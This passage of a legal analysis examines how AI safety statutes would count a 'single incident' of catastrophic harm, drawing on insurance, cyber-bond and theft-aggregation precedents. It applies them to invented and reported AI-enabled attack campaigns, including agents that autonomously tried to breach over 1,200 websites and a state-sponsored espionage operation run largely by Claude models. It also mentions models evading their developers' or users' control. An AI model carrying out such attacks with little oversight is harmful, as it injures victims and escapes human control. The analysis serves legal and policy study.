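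In September 2024, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held that the Covid-19 pandemic was a "catastrophe" under a reinsurance contract. According to Law360's *England and Wales Court of Appeal* (2024), the court ruled that a catastrophe did not have to be sudden or involve physical damage, which preserved a recovery of £69.3 million. English courts had not interpreted the word before, according to HFW's *Reinsurance, catastrophes and hours clauses*.

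The High Court had reached the same result that February, in Covéa's case and in a similar one brought by the insurer Markel. The arbitrators in both cases had described the catastrophe as the outbreak together with the disruption that led to the order of March 18 closing schools and nurseries. Fenchurch Law's *Covid "Catastrophe" Triggers BI Reinsurance* quotes the judge's view that "the pandemic and the response thereto could not be disentangled". In *Various Eateries* the courts had separated the two and counted only the government's measures. The rulings are compatible because a catastrophe, unlike an occurrence, does not have to happen at a particular time and place.

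UnipolSai also argued that the contract's hours clause, which set a period of 168 hours, allowed Covéa to count only the first week of each nursery's lost income. The court disagreed. It treated a nursery's loss as happening when the restriction began, so a closure that started within the 168 hours counted in full. If a nursery lost £1,000 a day for 100 days, UnipolSai's reading would include £7,000 of that loss and the court's would include all £100,000.

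This case would be of little help to a regulator trying to add separate AI-enabled attacks together, because the AI laws add up harm by incident rather than by catastrophe.

### Why cyber insurers define the event first

An insurer with thousands of cyber customers worries that one failure will hit many of them at once. It can pass on part of this risk by buying reinsurance or sponsoring a catastrophe bond. Investors lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens before the bond ends. The insurer Beazley arranged a $45 million bond that pays if claims from a cyberattack exceed $300 million, according to ITPro's *UK insurer announces 'world-first' cyber catastrophe bond*.

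Suppose an attack costs 400 of an insurer's customers $1 million each. The $400 million in claims passes the $300 million threshold only if the attack counts as one event. If each customer's loss counts as a separate event, every loss falls far below the threshold and the investors keep their money.

The parties to a bond have strong reasons to agree beforehand on when many claims count as one event. The bond's price depends on how likely the event is, which nobody can estimate without knowing what the event would include. Investors also cannot inspect thousands of claims by companies they have never dealt with, and a dispute over how many events occurred could tie up their money long after the bond was due to end.

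Bonds differ in how much room they leave for dispute. *How important is liquidity to accessing ILS capital for cyber re/insurance* describes two common triggers. An indemnity trigger is based on the losses of the insurer that sponsored the bond, while an industry loss index uses an independent agency's report of what a disaster cost insurers as a whole. With either trigger, someone still has to decide which claims belong to the disaster.

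A parametric trigger avoids that question by relying on a measurement. The reinsurer Hannover Re sponsored a $13.75 million bond, Cumulus Re, that pays if particular cloud computing services in particular parts of the United States stay down for longer than a set waiting period (Araullo, *Hannover Re partners up for cloud outage cat bond*). Parametrix, a cloud monitoring company, designed the trigger and checks whether an outage has met it. Hannover Re renewed the arrangement in 2026 with a $35 million bond of the same kind, Artemis reported. Who or what caused the outage makes no difference, and nobody has to add up claims. The disadvantage is that a disaster outside these terms does not count, however large. A failure at an AI company would trigger the bond only if it took down one of the listed cloud services.

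Measuring an outage's length does not remove every difficulty, because the same outage can last longer for some customers than for others. When Amazon's cloud service failed in one region, its services were completely unavailable for about two and a half hours, but some customers may have been without them for more than twelve. Artemis reported Parametrix's view that a twelve-hour outage could trigger some ordinary cyber policies, but that too few would pay out for the event to be a catastrophe.

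### Actor, malware, provider or clock

A contract that does not use a measurement has to specify what connects the losses. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Catastrophic cyber risk expert panel discussion* (2023) notes that there is no universal definition of a catastrophe, because the definition depends on context and risk tolerance. Possible links between losses include a shared attacker, piece of malware, software flaw or failed supplier. A contract can narrow any of these links with a time limit.

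A shared attacker is the most natural link between attacks in a campaign, but an insurer may not find out who was responsible for months, if ever. *Cyber Catastrophes Explained*, by Kovrr, a company that sells cyber risk models, defines a cyber catastrophe as a rare event that seriously harms many insured companies. The event starts with a disruption at a service provider or in a technology, and the same disruption then repeats wherever it can. Kovrr considers it an advantage that this definition doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker.

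The same document estimates that an attack typically lasts one to six months, and suggests that period as a basis for an hours clause. Six months is about 26 times as long as the week in Covéa's contract. A period that long would suit malware that keeps spreading to new victims, but it would also be more likely to include unrelated losses.

### NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage

According to Moody's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, cyber catastrophe models mainly cover widespread malware and the failure of important technology services. Each danger has a well-known example.

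On June 27, 2017, attackers hid malware in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The malware, NotPetya, looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It spread through company networks to victims around the world, including the shipping company Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

A faulty update, not an attack, caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024. The security company sent the update to its customers, crashing about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Parametrix estimated that the outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that.

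| What joins the losses | NotPetya | CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|
| Same attacker | One event, once someone has identified the attacker | No attacker, so the losses stay separate |
| Same malware | One event | No malware, so the losses stay separate |
| Same software flaw that attackers exploited | One event, but it may take in other attacks | Nobody exploited a flaw |
| Same failed provider or technology | Depends on how widely the contract defines the technology | One event |
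| Same cause, with all losses starting within 72 hours | Probably one event | One event |

Most people would call each of these disasters one event, but several of the definitions fail for one or the other. Under the first definition, insurers would have waited nearly eight months for an official attribution of NotPetya, because the American and British governments did not publicly blame the Russian military until February 2018. A definition by provider would cover the NotPetya victims who used M.E.Doc, but not those who caught the malware from a connected network and had never been customers of the company that made the program. Kovrr's wording handles this better than a list of suppliers would, because it covers a disruption that repeats itself through a technology.

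A shared software flaw is the riskiest basis for adding losses together. NotPetya spread partly through a weakness in Windows that another piece of malware, WannaCry, had exploited six weeks earlier. Western governments attributed WannaCry to North Korea. A contract that combined all losses from one flaw over six months could therefore join unrelated attacks by two countries, while a 72-hour limit would keep them separate.

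A time limit alone is not enough to define a single event. Hours before the CrowdStrike update, Microsoft's cloud service in the central United States failed for unrelated reasons. A clause that joined all computer failures within 72 hours would have counted these two accidents at different companies as one event.

### Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Harrods

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit set up by the insurance industry, grades cyber disasters on a scale like the one for hurricanes. In April 2025, criminals attacked the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, disrupting their business and stealing customers' data. In its first public assessment of a live case, the Centre treated the two attacks as one combined event.

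The Centre gave three reasons for treating the attacks as one event, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*. One actor was probably responsible for both attacks, the companies disclosed them at about the same time in late April, and the attackers used similar methods. The Centre put the total cost at £270 million to £440 million and classed the event as Category 2. Retail Systems' *M&S and Co-op cyber attacks deemed Category 2 Systemic Event* explains that the category depends on the financial impact and on how many parties an event affects, so combining attacks can raise it.

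An English court applying the word "event" in a contract might well have counted two events. The Centre's three factors resemble the unities of cause, time and purpose, but the retailers were separate companies, and each attack could have succeeded or failed independently of the other. The arbitrators in the *Aioi* case reasoned in much the same way about September 11. The Centre was measuring the effect on the British economy, not interpreting a contract.

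Its first factor is also less simple than it looks, because similar methods are weak evidence of a single attacker when many people can rent them. Security Affairs' *The financial impact of Marks & Spencer and Co-op cyberattacks* explains that DragonForce, the group linked to the attacks, runs a service that lets other criminals use its tools. Two attacks with DragonForce's software could therefore come from one gang or from two separate customers.

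Harrods, another retailer, suffered an attack at around the same time, and the same group claimed responsibility. The Centre left it out because too little was known about its cause and impact, so close timing and a claim of responsibility were evidently not enough. The Centre could not yet link the Harrods attack to the others, but it did not rule out a link. If investigators later showed that the same people had used the same methods, the Centre's own factors would favor adding Harrods to the event, months after it had announced the total.

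## Can insurance precedents guide the reading of AI statutes?

A judge who has to decide whether forty AI-enabled attacks are a "single incident" could look for help in more than a century of insurance decisions. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. AI laws and insurance policies raise the same problem, which is when to count related harms together.
2. Courts have studied that problem in insurance cases for decades.
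3. Legislators chose a familiar kind of phrase, so they probably expected courts to read it in the familiar way.

Each premise is partly true, which makes the insurance cases worth reading but does not show that a court should follow them.

### Two courts that considered borrowing

Some states have statutes that cap what a government agency must pay for one incident, so their courts have had to decide how many incidents occurred. New Mexico's highest court borrowed from insurance law to do this, but Florida's highest court refused to.

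In *Folz v. State* (Ransom, 1990), a truck lost its brakes on a mountain road and hit five vehicles within 600 feet at a resurfacing site. A jury found the state's highway department 45 percent at fault, which made its share of the damages about $652,000. State law capped the department's liability at $500,000 for all claims "arising out of a single occurrence" but did not define that phrase. The victims argued that each collision was a separate occurrence with its own cap.

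Ransom described the effect test, the cause test and an event test like New York's, citing insurance cases for each, but adopted none of them unchanged. He rejected the effect test because the statute already had a separate limit for each injured person. The cause test did not explain how to treat the department's several mistakes in planning and supervising the work. Under his new rule, injuries belong to one occurrence if they fall within a single risk that the agency created and one particular event triggers them all. The driver's loss of control was that event, so the cap applied once.

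Ransom illustrated the limits of this rule with an insurance case from Mobile, Alabama, where floods after three heavy rains led to more than 200 lawsuits against the city. The court counted the city's failures at particular drains, not the storms or the damaged homes. Ransom explained that each drain had created its own risk.

In 2020, the Florida Supreme Court decided *Barnett v. Department of Financial Services*, which concerned a man who shot his estranged wife and five of her children, killing her and four of the children. A state agency had investigated the family and closed its file months earlier. Florida capped the state's liability at $200,000 for all claims "arising out of the same incident or occurrence". The children's representatives relied on the Florida restaurant case, in which the same court had counted the shootings of two people as two occurrences under an insurance policy.

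The court called this argument "unhelpful and unpersuasive". The restaurant's policy had defined an occurrence as an "accident", a word the statute did not use. The court counted one incident because people commonly talk about a mass shooting as one event with several victims.

*Barnett* is closer to the AI laws than *Folz* is, because Florida's phrase includes the word "incident" and linking words similar to theirs. The state argued that the incident was the agency's careless investigation. The court disagreed, because dictionaries define an incident as an event or happening, which describes a shooting better than a failure to act. It added that a claim does not "arise" until somebody suffers harm. By the same reasoning, the incident in an AI law would be the attack, not the developer's earlier decision to release the model.

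Both courts refused to count by victim, and the AI laws rule out that method even more clearly. If each victim were a separate incident, no incident could kill more than 50 people.

### Do the premises hold?

Insurance disputes and the AI laws both involve counting related harms, but at different times. Insurers and policyholders usually count occurrences after a loss to settle who pays how much, while the AI laws mostly require a developer to judge a risk before anyone is hurt. New York's test can depend on whether two walls fell 50 minutes apart, so it is little help to a company that does not know what attacks will happen.

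Insurers also sometimes have to decide in advance what would count as one event, for example to price a cyber bond. One kind of critical safety incident involves catastrophic harm that has already happened, so a court would know the dates, places and casualties, as it would in an insurance case. The precedents are therefore more useful for deciding whether a developer should have reported a catastrophe than for deciding what its risk assessment should cover.

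A judge could borrow a test from insurance law, but would have to choose which one, because decades of study have not produced agreement. Simpson Thacher's *Eleventh Circuit Rules That Parkland Mass Shooting Constitutes A Single "Occurrence"* (2025) notes that courts have reached different counts in gun-injury cases even when they applied the same cause-based test or read similar policy wording. The results depended mainly on facts such as the time between shots.

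The claim about familiar wording is the weakest. Insurance policies usually count by "occurrence", "accident" or "event" rather than "incident". This difference may not matter much, because Justice Wilson, who dissented in part in *Folz*, cited an insurance ruling that used "event" and "incident" interchangeably with "occurrence". But a legislature can adopt a settled meaning only if one exists, and the Second Circuit found none for "occurrence" in the World Trade Center case. The drafters could also have taken "single incident" from outside insurance, since Congress had used it in a law on mass killings.

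The AI laws also have no equivalent of the "continuous or repeated exposure" sentence in many insurance policies, which helped Hogan combine the asbestos claims. A regulator who wanted to combine months of small attacks would do better to cite *EOTT*, the diesel theft case, because it did not depend on that sentence.

A deeper objection is that a policy is a bargain whose parties can choose broad or narrow aggregating words, while a statute has to mean the same thing for every developer. The World Trade Center insurers did not all get the same count because their policies were worded differently. A court interpreting a statute also relies on its text, purpose and drafting record rather than on what contracting parties intended. In California, that record includes the deletion of "scheme, or course of conduct".

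Legislators also choose their words, so insurance cases that compare different wordings are still useful. English courts distinguish an "event" from an "originating cause", which is broader. This makes it harder to argue that "single incident" covers everything with a common origin, since the drafters could have used broader wording.

### Who gets the benefit of unclear wording

Courts often read an unclear policy against the insurer that wrote it, and this can determine how many occurrences they find. The policyholder in the Florida restaurant case wanted two occurrences. In another case, families sued the Broward County sheriff for failing to secure a high school in Parkland, Florida, where a gunman killed 17 people in 2018. The sheriff wanted the shooting treated as one occurrence because he had to pay a self-insured retention for each. His insurer, Evanston, argued that every gunshot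 that injured someone was a separate occurrence.

The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, ruled for the sheriff in November 2025. According to Simpson Thacher, the court read the restaurant case as holding only that "occurrence" was ambiguous in a shooting with several victims. The word could refer to the policyholder's negligence or to the gunman's acts, and Florida law resolves such ambiguity in the policyholder's favor. Under that rule, the same definition produced two occurrences for the restaurant and one for the sheriff, so neither count shows what the word ordinarily means.

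The Florida Supreme Court had already applied *Barnett* to Parkland and counted one incident under the liability cap. It would have used a different tie-breaker if it had needed one, because Florida courts give laws that allow people to sue the state a narrow reading that favors the government.

California also protects a policyholder's reasonable expectations when the wording is unclear. United Policyholders' *'Quirky' TCPA Coverage Ruling Is Policy Interpretation Clinic* describes a dispute between Yahoo and an AIG company in which the state's highest court confirmed this rule. But a court may look at other evidence first. The Ninth Circuit (2026) did so under California law after finding a county's policy limits ambiguous, but the Eleventh Circuit refused to consider the sheriff's negotiations with Evanston at all.

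The rule that ambiguous insurance policies are read against the insurer doesn't apply to statutes. A developer might instead rely on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. It would argue that because the AI laws carry maximum penalties of $1 million or more, a court should choose the narrower reading and treat the attacks as separate incidents.

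This argument faces two obstacles in California. First, the penalties are civil, and the state's highest court contrasted civil laws with criminal ones when it explained narrow reading in *People v. Pennington* (2017), which the legal research company Alexi excerpts. Second, even in criminal cases, lenity applies only if two reasonable readings "stand in relative equipoise", or are about equally strong, according to Alexi's excerpt from *Guillory v. Superior Court* (2003). A developer therefore could not win simply by showing that "single incident" is vague.

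A court that consults insurance cases can allow for these tie-breakers by giving more weight to rulings that did not depend on them, such as *Nicor*, which the insurers won. The English rulings are also useful because judges there start without a preference for a broad or narrow reading.

### One phrase, three state rules

If each state's courts used their own insurance law, the same definition could have three meanings. Suppose one group uses AI models to attack forty cities over two days. A California court could count one incident because the group's plan links the attacks, although *Apex* might require the attacks to be closer together. A New York court would probably count forty incidents, because the attacks are far apart and none causes the next.

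An Illinois court would ask whether each loss resulted from "a separate and intervening human act." If a person launched each of forty attacks, the court would find forty such acts. If a model escaped its developer's control and launched all forty by itself, the rule would not give a clear answer, because no human acted between one attack and the next.

If courts in the three states each read the definition differently, much of the uniformity that New York and Illinois gained by adopting California's wording would be lost. A judge in one state would therefore have good reason to look at how courts in the other two had read the AI definition before turning to insurance cases.

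### SB 3444: when the developer would want one total

Adding harms together usually increases a developer's duties under the three AI laws, but it would have benefited developers under an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and follow the protocol.

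A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. A frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through conduct that occurred without meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a human committed it.

Suppose a model, acting by itself, carries out fifty attacks that kill two people each. If the attacks count separately, none is a critical harm, and the bill would not stop the families from suing the developer for negligence. If they count together, the hundred deaths are a critical harm and the developer is protected against all the claims. The developer would therefore argue for adding them up, and the bill's definition of critical harm supported that argument because it had no single-incident limit. Under that reading, the families of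 the first 98 victims might have had a claim until the fiftieth attack and then lost it.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that the bill offered "near total protection from liability" in exchange for a weak requirement. Anat Lior of Drexel University said intent or recklessness is not a common standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities. Neither criticism was about how to count the harms.

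BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) shows that the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026, without having passed either chamber. SB 315, which became law, has no such shield.

A general rule that courts should read such thresholds broadly would not always protect the public. A broad reading widens a reporting duty under one law, but under SB 3444 it could widen an immunity.

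### California's rule on adding thefts together

California's criminal courts have considered when several small thefts become one large one, a question much like the one about small AI-enabled thefts. In *People v. Bailey* (Gibson, 1961), a woman told a county welfare office that the man living in her home was only a lodger and had later moved out. Because of these statements, she received $3,064 she was not entitled to, in payments of less than $200 each. A theft of more than $200 was grand theft, a more serious crime than petty theft.

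Gibson held that a jury could add the payments together if "one intention, one general impulse, and one plan" lay behind them. The theft statute then expressly allowed adding thefts together only when employees stole from their employers over a 12-month period. The court still added Bailey's payments together, even though this made her crime more serious. This helps a regulator because it shows that a California court may add harms together under a penal law that does not direct it to. But the theft statute did not require a "single" theft, so Gibson did not have to reconcile adding the payments with that word.

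In *People v. Whitmer* (2014), a defendant invoked the rule to argue that his thefts were one crime. He managed a motorcycle dealership and had arranged 20 fraudulent sales on 13 dates under a single scheme, costing the business more than $250,000. Each sale was large enough to be grand theft. The California Supreme Court held that separate thefts can be separate crimes even under one scheme, because a repeat thief should not get a "felony discount". It distinguished *Bailey* as a case of one deception followed by a series of payments. It still reversed the manager's 20 convictions, because appeals courts had applied the more lenient rule for decades and he could not have foreseen the change.

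*Whitmer* separates the question of whether losses can be added to reach a threshold from the question of how many wrongs someone has committed. Courts in insurance cases usually answer the two together. The *Whitmer* court pointed to a sentencing law that added losses from several convictions if they arose "from a common scheme or plan". Under that law, crimes could lead to separate convictions and their losses could still be added together. A state could similarly argue that three attacks that each kill 60 people require three reports, even if it would add up the harm from smaller attacks to reach the threshold.

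California lawmakers have since written the *Bailey* rule into statute through AB 2356, according to a state Senate analysis. *Penal Code section 487* now lets prosecutors add together the value taken in "distinct but related acts", including thefts from different victims in different counties, if the acts were part of one plan. Evidence of a plan can include that the acts involved the same defendants, were similar or occurred within 90 days. If a thief takes $100 from each of ten people in a month under one plan, the $1,000 total exceeds the current $950 threshold.

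In November 2024, California voters went further by allowing prosecutors to add thefts together under another section without proving a single plan (California Department of Justice, *Proposition 36*, 2024).

These laws are closer to AI statutes than insurance policies are, because they set a public threshold that the state enforces. But they suggest a narrow reading of "single incident" in SB 53. California's lawmakers knew how to write that separate but related acts count together, and they did not write it in SB 53. *Bailey* weakens this inference, because Gibson went beyond the adding that the statute expressly allowed.

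### "Single incident" and "occasion" in federal law

The closest match in wording comes from a federal law passed after the 2012 school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut. *Mass Murder with Firearms* (Krouse and Richardson, 2015) reports that Congress defined mass killings as "3 or more killings in a single incident". Like the AI laws, this definition sets a minimum number of victims and requires one incident.

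In ordinary usage, someone who murders three people over a year is a serial killer and has not committed a mass killing, even if he planned all three murders from the start. That supports treating attacks months apart as separate incidents. It helps less with forty simultaneous attacks in different cities, because the federal definition of "mass killing" does not explain "single incident" either. That definition also matters mainly for federal help with investigations, so people have less reason to litigate its limits than they would with a $1 million penalty at stake.

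The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wooden v. United States* (2022) offers a fuller test, although for the word "occasion" rather than "incident". In one evening, William Wooden and three others broke through the inside walls of a storage facility and stole from ten units. He pleaded guilty to ten burglaries. Years later, police found guns in his home, and a federal law required at least 15 years in prison if he had three earlier violent felonies "committed on occasions different from one another". Probation officials first recommended 21 to 27 months, but the trial court counted ten occasions and sentenced him to almost 16 years.

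The Supreme Court held that the crimes took place on one occasion. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "occasion" commonly means an event, occurrence, happening or episode. She said courts should consider how close the crimes were in time and place, and how similar or connected they were, including whether they shared a scheme or purpose. These factors resemble the English unities. She observed that courts had nearly always separated crimes committed a day or more apart, so a common plan would rarely be enough to join attacks spread over weeks.

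A finding of one occasion helped Wooden, but a finding of one incident would usually hurt a developer. This difference matters if a court applies lenity, which resolves ambiguity in the defendant's favor. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Wooden* but wanted lenity to decide such cases, because a list of factors could lead to inconsistent outcomes. Lenity favored finding one occasion in *Wooden*, but if it applied to the AI laws at all, it would favor finding forty incidents rather than one.

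### What insurance law can supply

Insurance law gives judges distinctions that neither the AI laws nor the federal definition of mass killings provides. If a lawyer argues that forty attacks are one incident, a judge can ask whether they are linked by a common cause, a plan, an unbroken chain of events, or closeness in time and place. Each answer has different consequences, many of which have already come up in insurance cases.

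A judge can also test a proposed rule against these cases. A rule that a shared plan is enough to make one incident would join the 653 diesel thefts over eleven months, and the judge can ask whether anyone would call those a "single incident". A rule that every gap in time separates incidents would split the two Oakland vault burglaries, which one coordinated group carried out in little more than an hour.

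Insurance precedents don't bind a court reading an AI law. A court in California, New York or Illinois would be free to set aside its state's insurance rule, as Florida's was in *Barnett*.

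## Coordinated campaigns of AI-enabled attacks

Three invented cases show how much the choice of test matters when one group is behind many attacks. In each case the group uses a single frontier model, and the harm crosses the threshold if the attacks are counted together.

- **Case A:** The group's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, attack 40 hospitals in one night. Two people die at each hospital, 80 in all.
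- **Case B:** Over six months, the agents attack 2,000 firms. Each firm loses $600,000, for a total of $1.2 billion.
- **Case C:** In one session, a model helps the group make a weapon. The group releases it in five cities on different days, killing or seriously injuring 15 people in each, 75 in all.

A court could reach the threshold by joining only some of the attacks. In Case A, 26 hospitals with 52 deaths would be enough, as would four cities with 60 casualties in Case C. The margin is smaller in Case B, where it takes 1,667 firms to pass $1 billion. At a steady rate of attack, reaching that number would take five months. A 72-hour limit like those in property insurance would cover about 33 firms and $20 million.

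### Counting the three cases

If the "incident" is the attack, Cases B and C fall short. Case A could go either way, because people might describe a night of attacks on hospitals as one attack on the health system, especially if the hospitals belong to one network. That description fits less well if the hospitals are unconnected and in different states.

If "incident" means an act by the model, Case C meets the threshold, because the model helped only once. The result in Cases A and B depends on how the group used the agents. Sending them against every target with one instruction is arguably one act, while starting them separately for each target is many acts.

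Counting each session with a model as an incident would be worse still, because it would split even an attack on one company into dozens of incidents. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes a campaign with more than 1,000 sessions, about 70 for every company breached.

The insurance tests also give different counts. California's *EOTT* decision, on the diesel thefts, supports counting one incident in all three cases, since each involves an organized scheme. A scheme doesn't always need direct proof. The law firm Severson notes that the court in *Apex*, the case about the Oakland vaults, ruled without a trial because one gang with a common plan was the only plausible theory. But *Apex* also required closeness in time and space, which Cases B and C lack.

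In *Basler Turbo Conversions LLC v. HCC Ins. Co*, a federal court in Wisconsin denied a policyholder's request for a quick ruling that a series of thefts was one occurrence with a single $5,000 deductible (Griesbach, 2009). The thefts took place between January and July 2007, a period about as long as Case B.

Under Illinois's rule on intervening human acts, Case C is five incidents, because someone chose to release the weapon each time. A state could cite *Michigan Chemical* in reply, where one mistaken shipment counted as one occurrence even though it contaminated feed on many farms. The model's help resembles that shipment, but the group meant to kill, unlike the farmers, who did not know the feed was poisonous.

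Under New York's unfortunate-event test, the attacks in all three cases are separate. Case A might instead be a single unbroken chain if the agents broke into one hospital and the damage spread from there to the other 39.

In English law, Cases B and C are plainly many events. Case A is harder, because its attacks share a time and a purpose but not a place. *Aioi*, which treated the two World Trade Center attacks as two events, suggests that Case A is forty events. But in *Simmonds v Gammell* in 2016, the same court upheld arbitrators who had found one event, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2016). Fenchurch Law's *One event or two* reports that the claims in that case accused the Port Authority of failing to provide adequate protective equipment after the attacks. Harm from the aftermath at one site is presumably harder to divide between two aircraft than the deaths on each flight.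 The deaths in Case A are easy to divide, because each happened at a particular hospital.

In the table, a count of one meets the threshold, and a separate count for each target does not.

| Reading or test | Case A: 40 hospitals, one night | Case B: 2,000 firms, six months | Case C: one weapon, five cities | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident = the attack | 1 or 40 | 2,000 | 5 | Timing, place and target |
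| Incident = the model's act | 1 if the group starts the agents once; 40 if it starts them for each target | 1 or 2,000, on the same basis | 1 | Tool: how often the group sets the model to work |
| Incident = the developer's release of the model | 1 | 1 | 1 | Tool: the same model throughout |
| Cause test, California | 1 under *EOTT*; unclear under *Apex* | 1 under *EOTT*; probably 2,000 under *Apex* | 1 under *EOTT*; probably 5 under *Apex* | Plan, limited by timing and place |
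| Cause test, Illinois | 40 if a person starts each attack; otherwise unclear | 2,000 if a person starts each attack; otherwise unclear | 5 | Human acts between the attacks |
| Unfortunate-event test, New York | 40 | 2,000 | 5 | Timing, place and the lack of a causal chain |
| Event, English law | Probably 40 | 2,000 | 5 | Place and target |
| Originating cause, English law | 1 | 1 | 1 | Common actor and plan |

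Only two of the tests in the table give one incident in every case. One treats the developer's release of the model as the incident, which fits the statutory text worst. The other uses "originating cause", a much wider phrase than "single incident". The narrower tests all require more than a common actor to treat attacks as one incident.

### Why a count of one is not enough

Even if all 40 hospital attacks are one incident, the deaths count only if the model's conduct is on the statutory list. SB 53, as archived by AGORA, lists cyberattacks and acts that would be crimes if a person committed them, but only when they happen "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Any one of these three, if meaningful, excludes the conduct from this part of the list. A group that closely directs its agents could therefore kill 80 people in a single incident without causing a catastrophe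 as the law defines it.

Case C does not have this problem because the entry on weapons requires expert-level assistance but has no condition about oversight. The entry can still apply if the group directs every step.

The law does not specify whose oversight matters, but a criminal's supervision probably counts. "Intervention" and "supervision" describe a hacker's orders quite naturally. The next entry on the list covers a model that evades the control of its "developer or user", so the drafters evidently thought of users as people who can control a model. A state could still argue that oversight means checking that the model does no harm, which a hacker urging it on is not doing.

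It is also unclear how much direction a person can give a model before the entry stops applying. An opening instruction cannot be enough to exclude an attack, because almost every attack by a customer starts with one. The entry would otherwise cover little except models that act against their users' wishes, and those already have their own entry.

Three real campaigns show how much the AI's autonomy can vary. In the least autonomous, a Russian-speaking ransomware group used Cursor's coding agent. The hackers kept refining their instructions until some attempts worked, and a researcher estimated that the AI made them 30 to 50 percent faster, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. This campaign would almost certainly fail the oversight condition.

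At the other extreme, a hacker started a campaign on September 25, 2026, by giving AI agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites by mid-October. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hacker had no further work to do after starting them. This campaign probably meets the condition.

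The hardest case of the three is the espionage operation described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude models against about 30 organizations. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but people chose the targets, approved the main steps and decided which data to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the next step.

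Anthropic described this arrangement both as "minimal human oversight" and as "human supervision", so each side in a lawsuit could quote its report. A person who can stop an attack at each important step is meaningfully supervising it, even if the decisions take only minutes. The operation probably fails the condition, although a state could argue otherwise if the approvals were automatic in practice.

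### How the count and the oversight condition interact

The more attacks a court joins into one incident, the more human involvement that incident is likely to include. Over six months, the group in Case B would probably choose new targets, read stolen files and set ransoms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, found that people still set the targets and reviewed the data taken, even when AI did much of the rest. A developer could argue that the group's continuing direction, which is the evidence linking the attacks, also proves human supervision.

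The state's best answer is that the oversight condition applies to the model's conduct, not to the whole incident. A group can plan a campaign in detail and still leave the agents unsupervised during each break-in, even if it reviews the stolen data afterward.

Another problem arises when people closely direct only some of the attacks in a campaign. Suppose the group in Case A closely directs 15 of the 40 attacks and leaves the other 25 to the agents. Those 25 attacks kill exactly 50 people, and the threshold is more than 50 deaths. If only deaths from the unsupervised attacks count, the campaign falls one death short.

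However, the definition counts harm from a single incident "involving" the listed conduct. If all 40 attacks are one incident, that incident involves 25 unsupervised attacks, so the state could count all 80 deaths. The developer would object that, on this reading, a single unsupervised attack could let the state count the deaths from 39 supervised ones. The wording favors the state, but a court might find that result hard to accept. The developer could also dispute a separate requirement, that its model materially contributed to the deaths in the supervised attacks.

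### How the cases compare with real campaigns

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes an early case of one person using AI to extort many organizations. The model made tactical and strategic decisions, but Anthropic wrote in November that people had still been directing the operation. A much faster campaign hit Taiwan's government in July 2026. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, describes 12 waves of attacks in four days. CybersecAsia's *Agentic AI breach via social engineer prompts stricter governance across the globe* (2026) gives the dates of the campaign that used Cursor.

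| Campaign | Targets | Duration | Human direction | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion by one criminal (Anthropic, August 2025) | At least 17 organizations | About a month | A person directed it; the model also made decisions | No total; ransom demands from $75,000 to over $500,000 |
| Chinese espionage (Anthropic, November 2025) | About 30, with a handful breached | Detected in mid-September 2025; full length not given | People did 10–20% of the work and approved the main steps | No financial figure |
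| Ransomware group using Cursor (CybersecAsia) | At least 7 firms on three continents | April 8 to May 21, 2026 | Close and repeated | No total given |
| Attacks on Taiwan's government (Tenable) | 21 connected systems mapped and 85 accounts breached, then further organizations | July 1–4, 2026 | Autonomous agents; amount of supervision unclear | More than 2,564 personnel records |
| Russian espionage (Anthropic, September 2026) | More than 20 organizations | Full length not given | People mainly adjusted automated workflows | Hundreds of gigabytes of data; no financial figure |
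| Attacks on online stores (Claims Journal) | More than 1,200 sites tried, over 100 companies breached | About three weeks, from September 25, 2026 | Brief opening instructions | Extent of data theft unknown |

None of these campaigns has a published loss near $1 billion. If each of the 17 victims in the August 2025 case had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the threshold. More than 2,000 victims would have to pay $500,000 each to cross it.

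The attacks on online stores come closest to Case B. The hacker breached about 33 companies a week, while Case B requires about 77. The hacker spent roughly $5,000 on AI, or $50 per successful breach. At that rate, the AI needed to breach 2,000 firms would cost $100,000, which is not much of an obstacle. Causing $600,000 of damage to each firm would be much harder than breaching its website. Still, a developer could hardly call an unsupervised campaign against more than a thousand targets unforeseeable.

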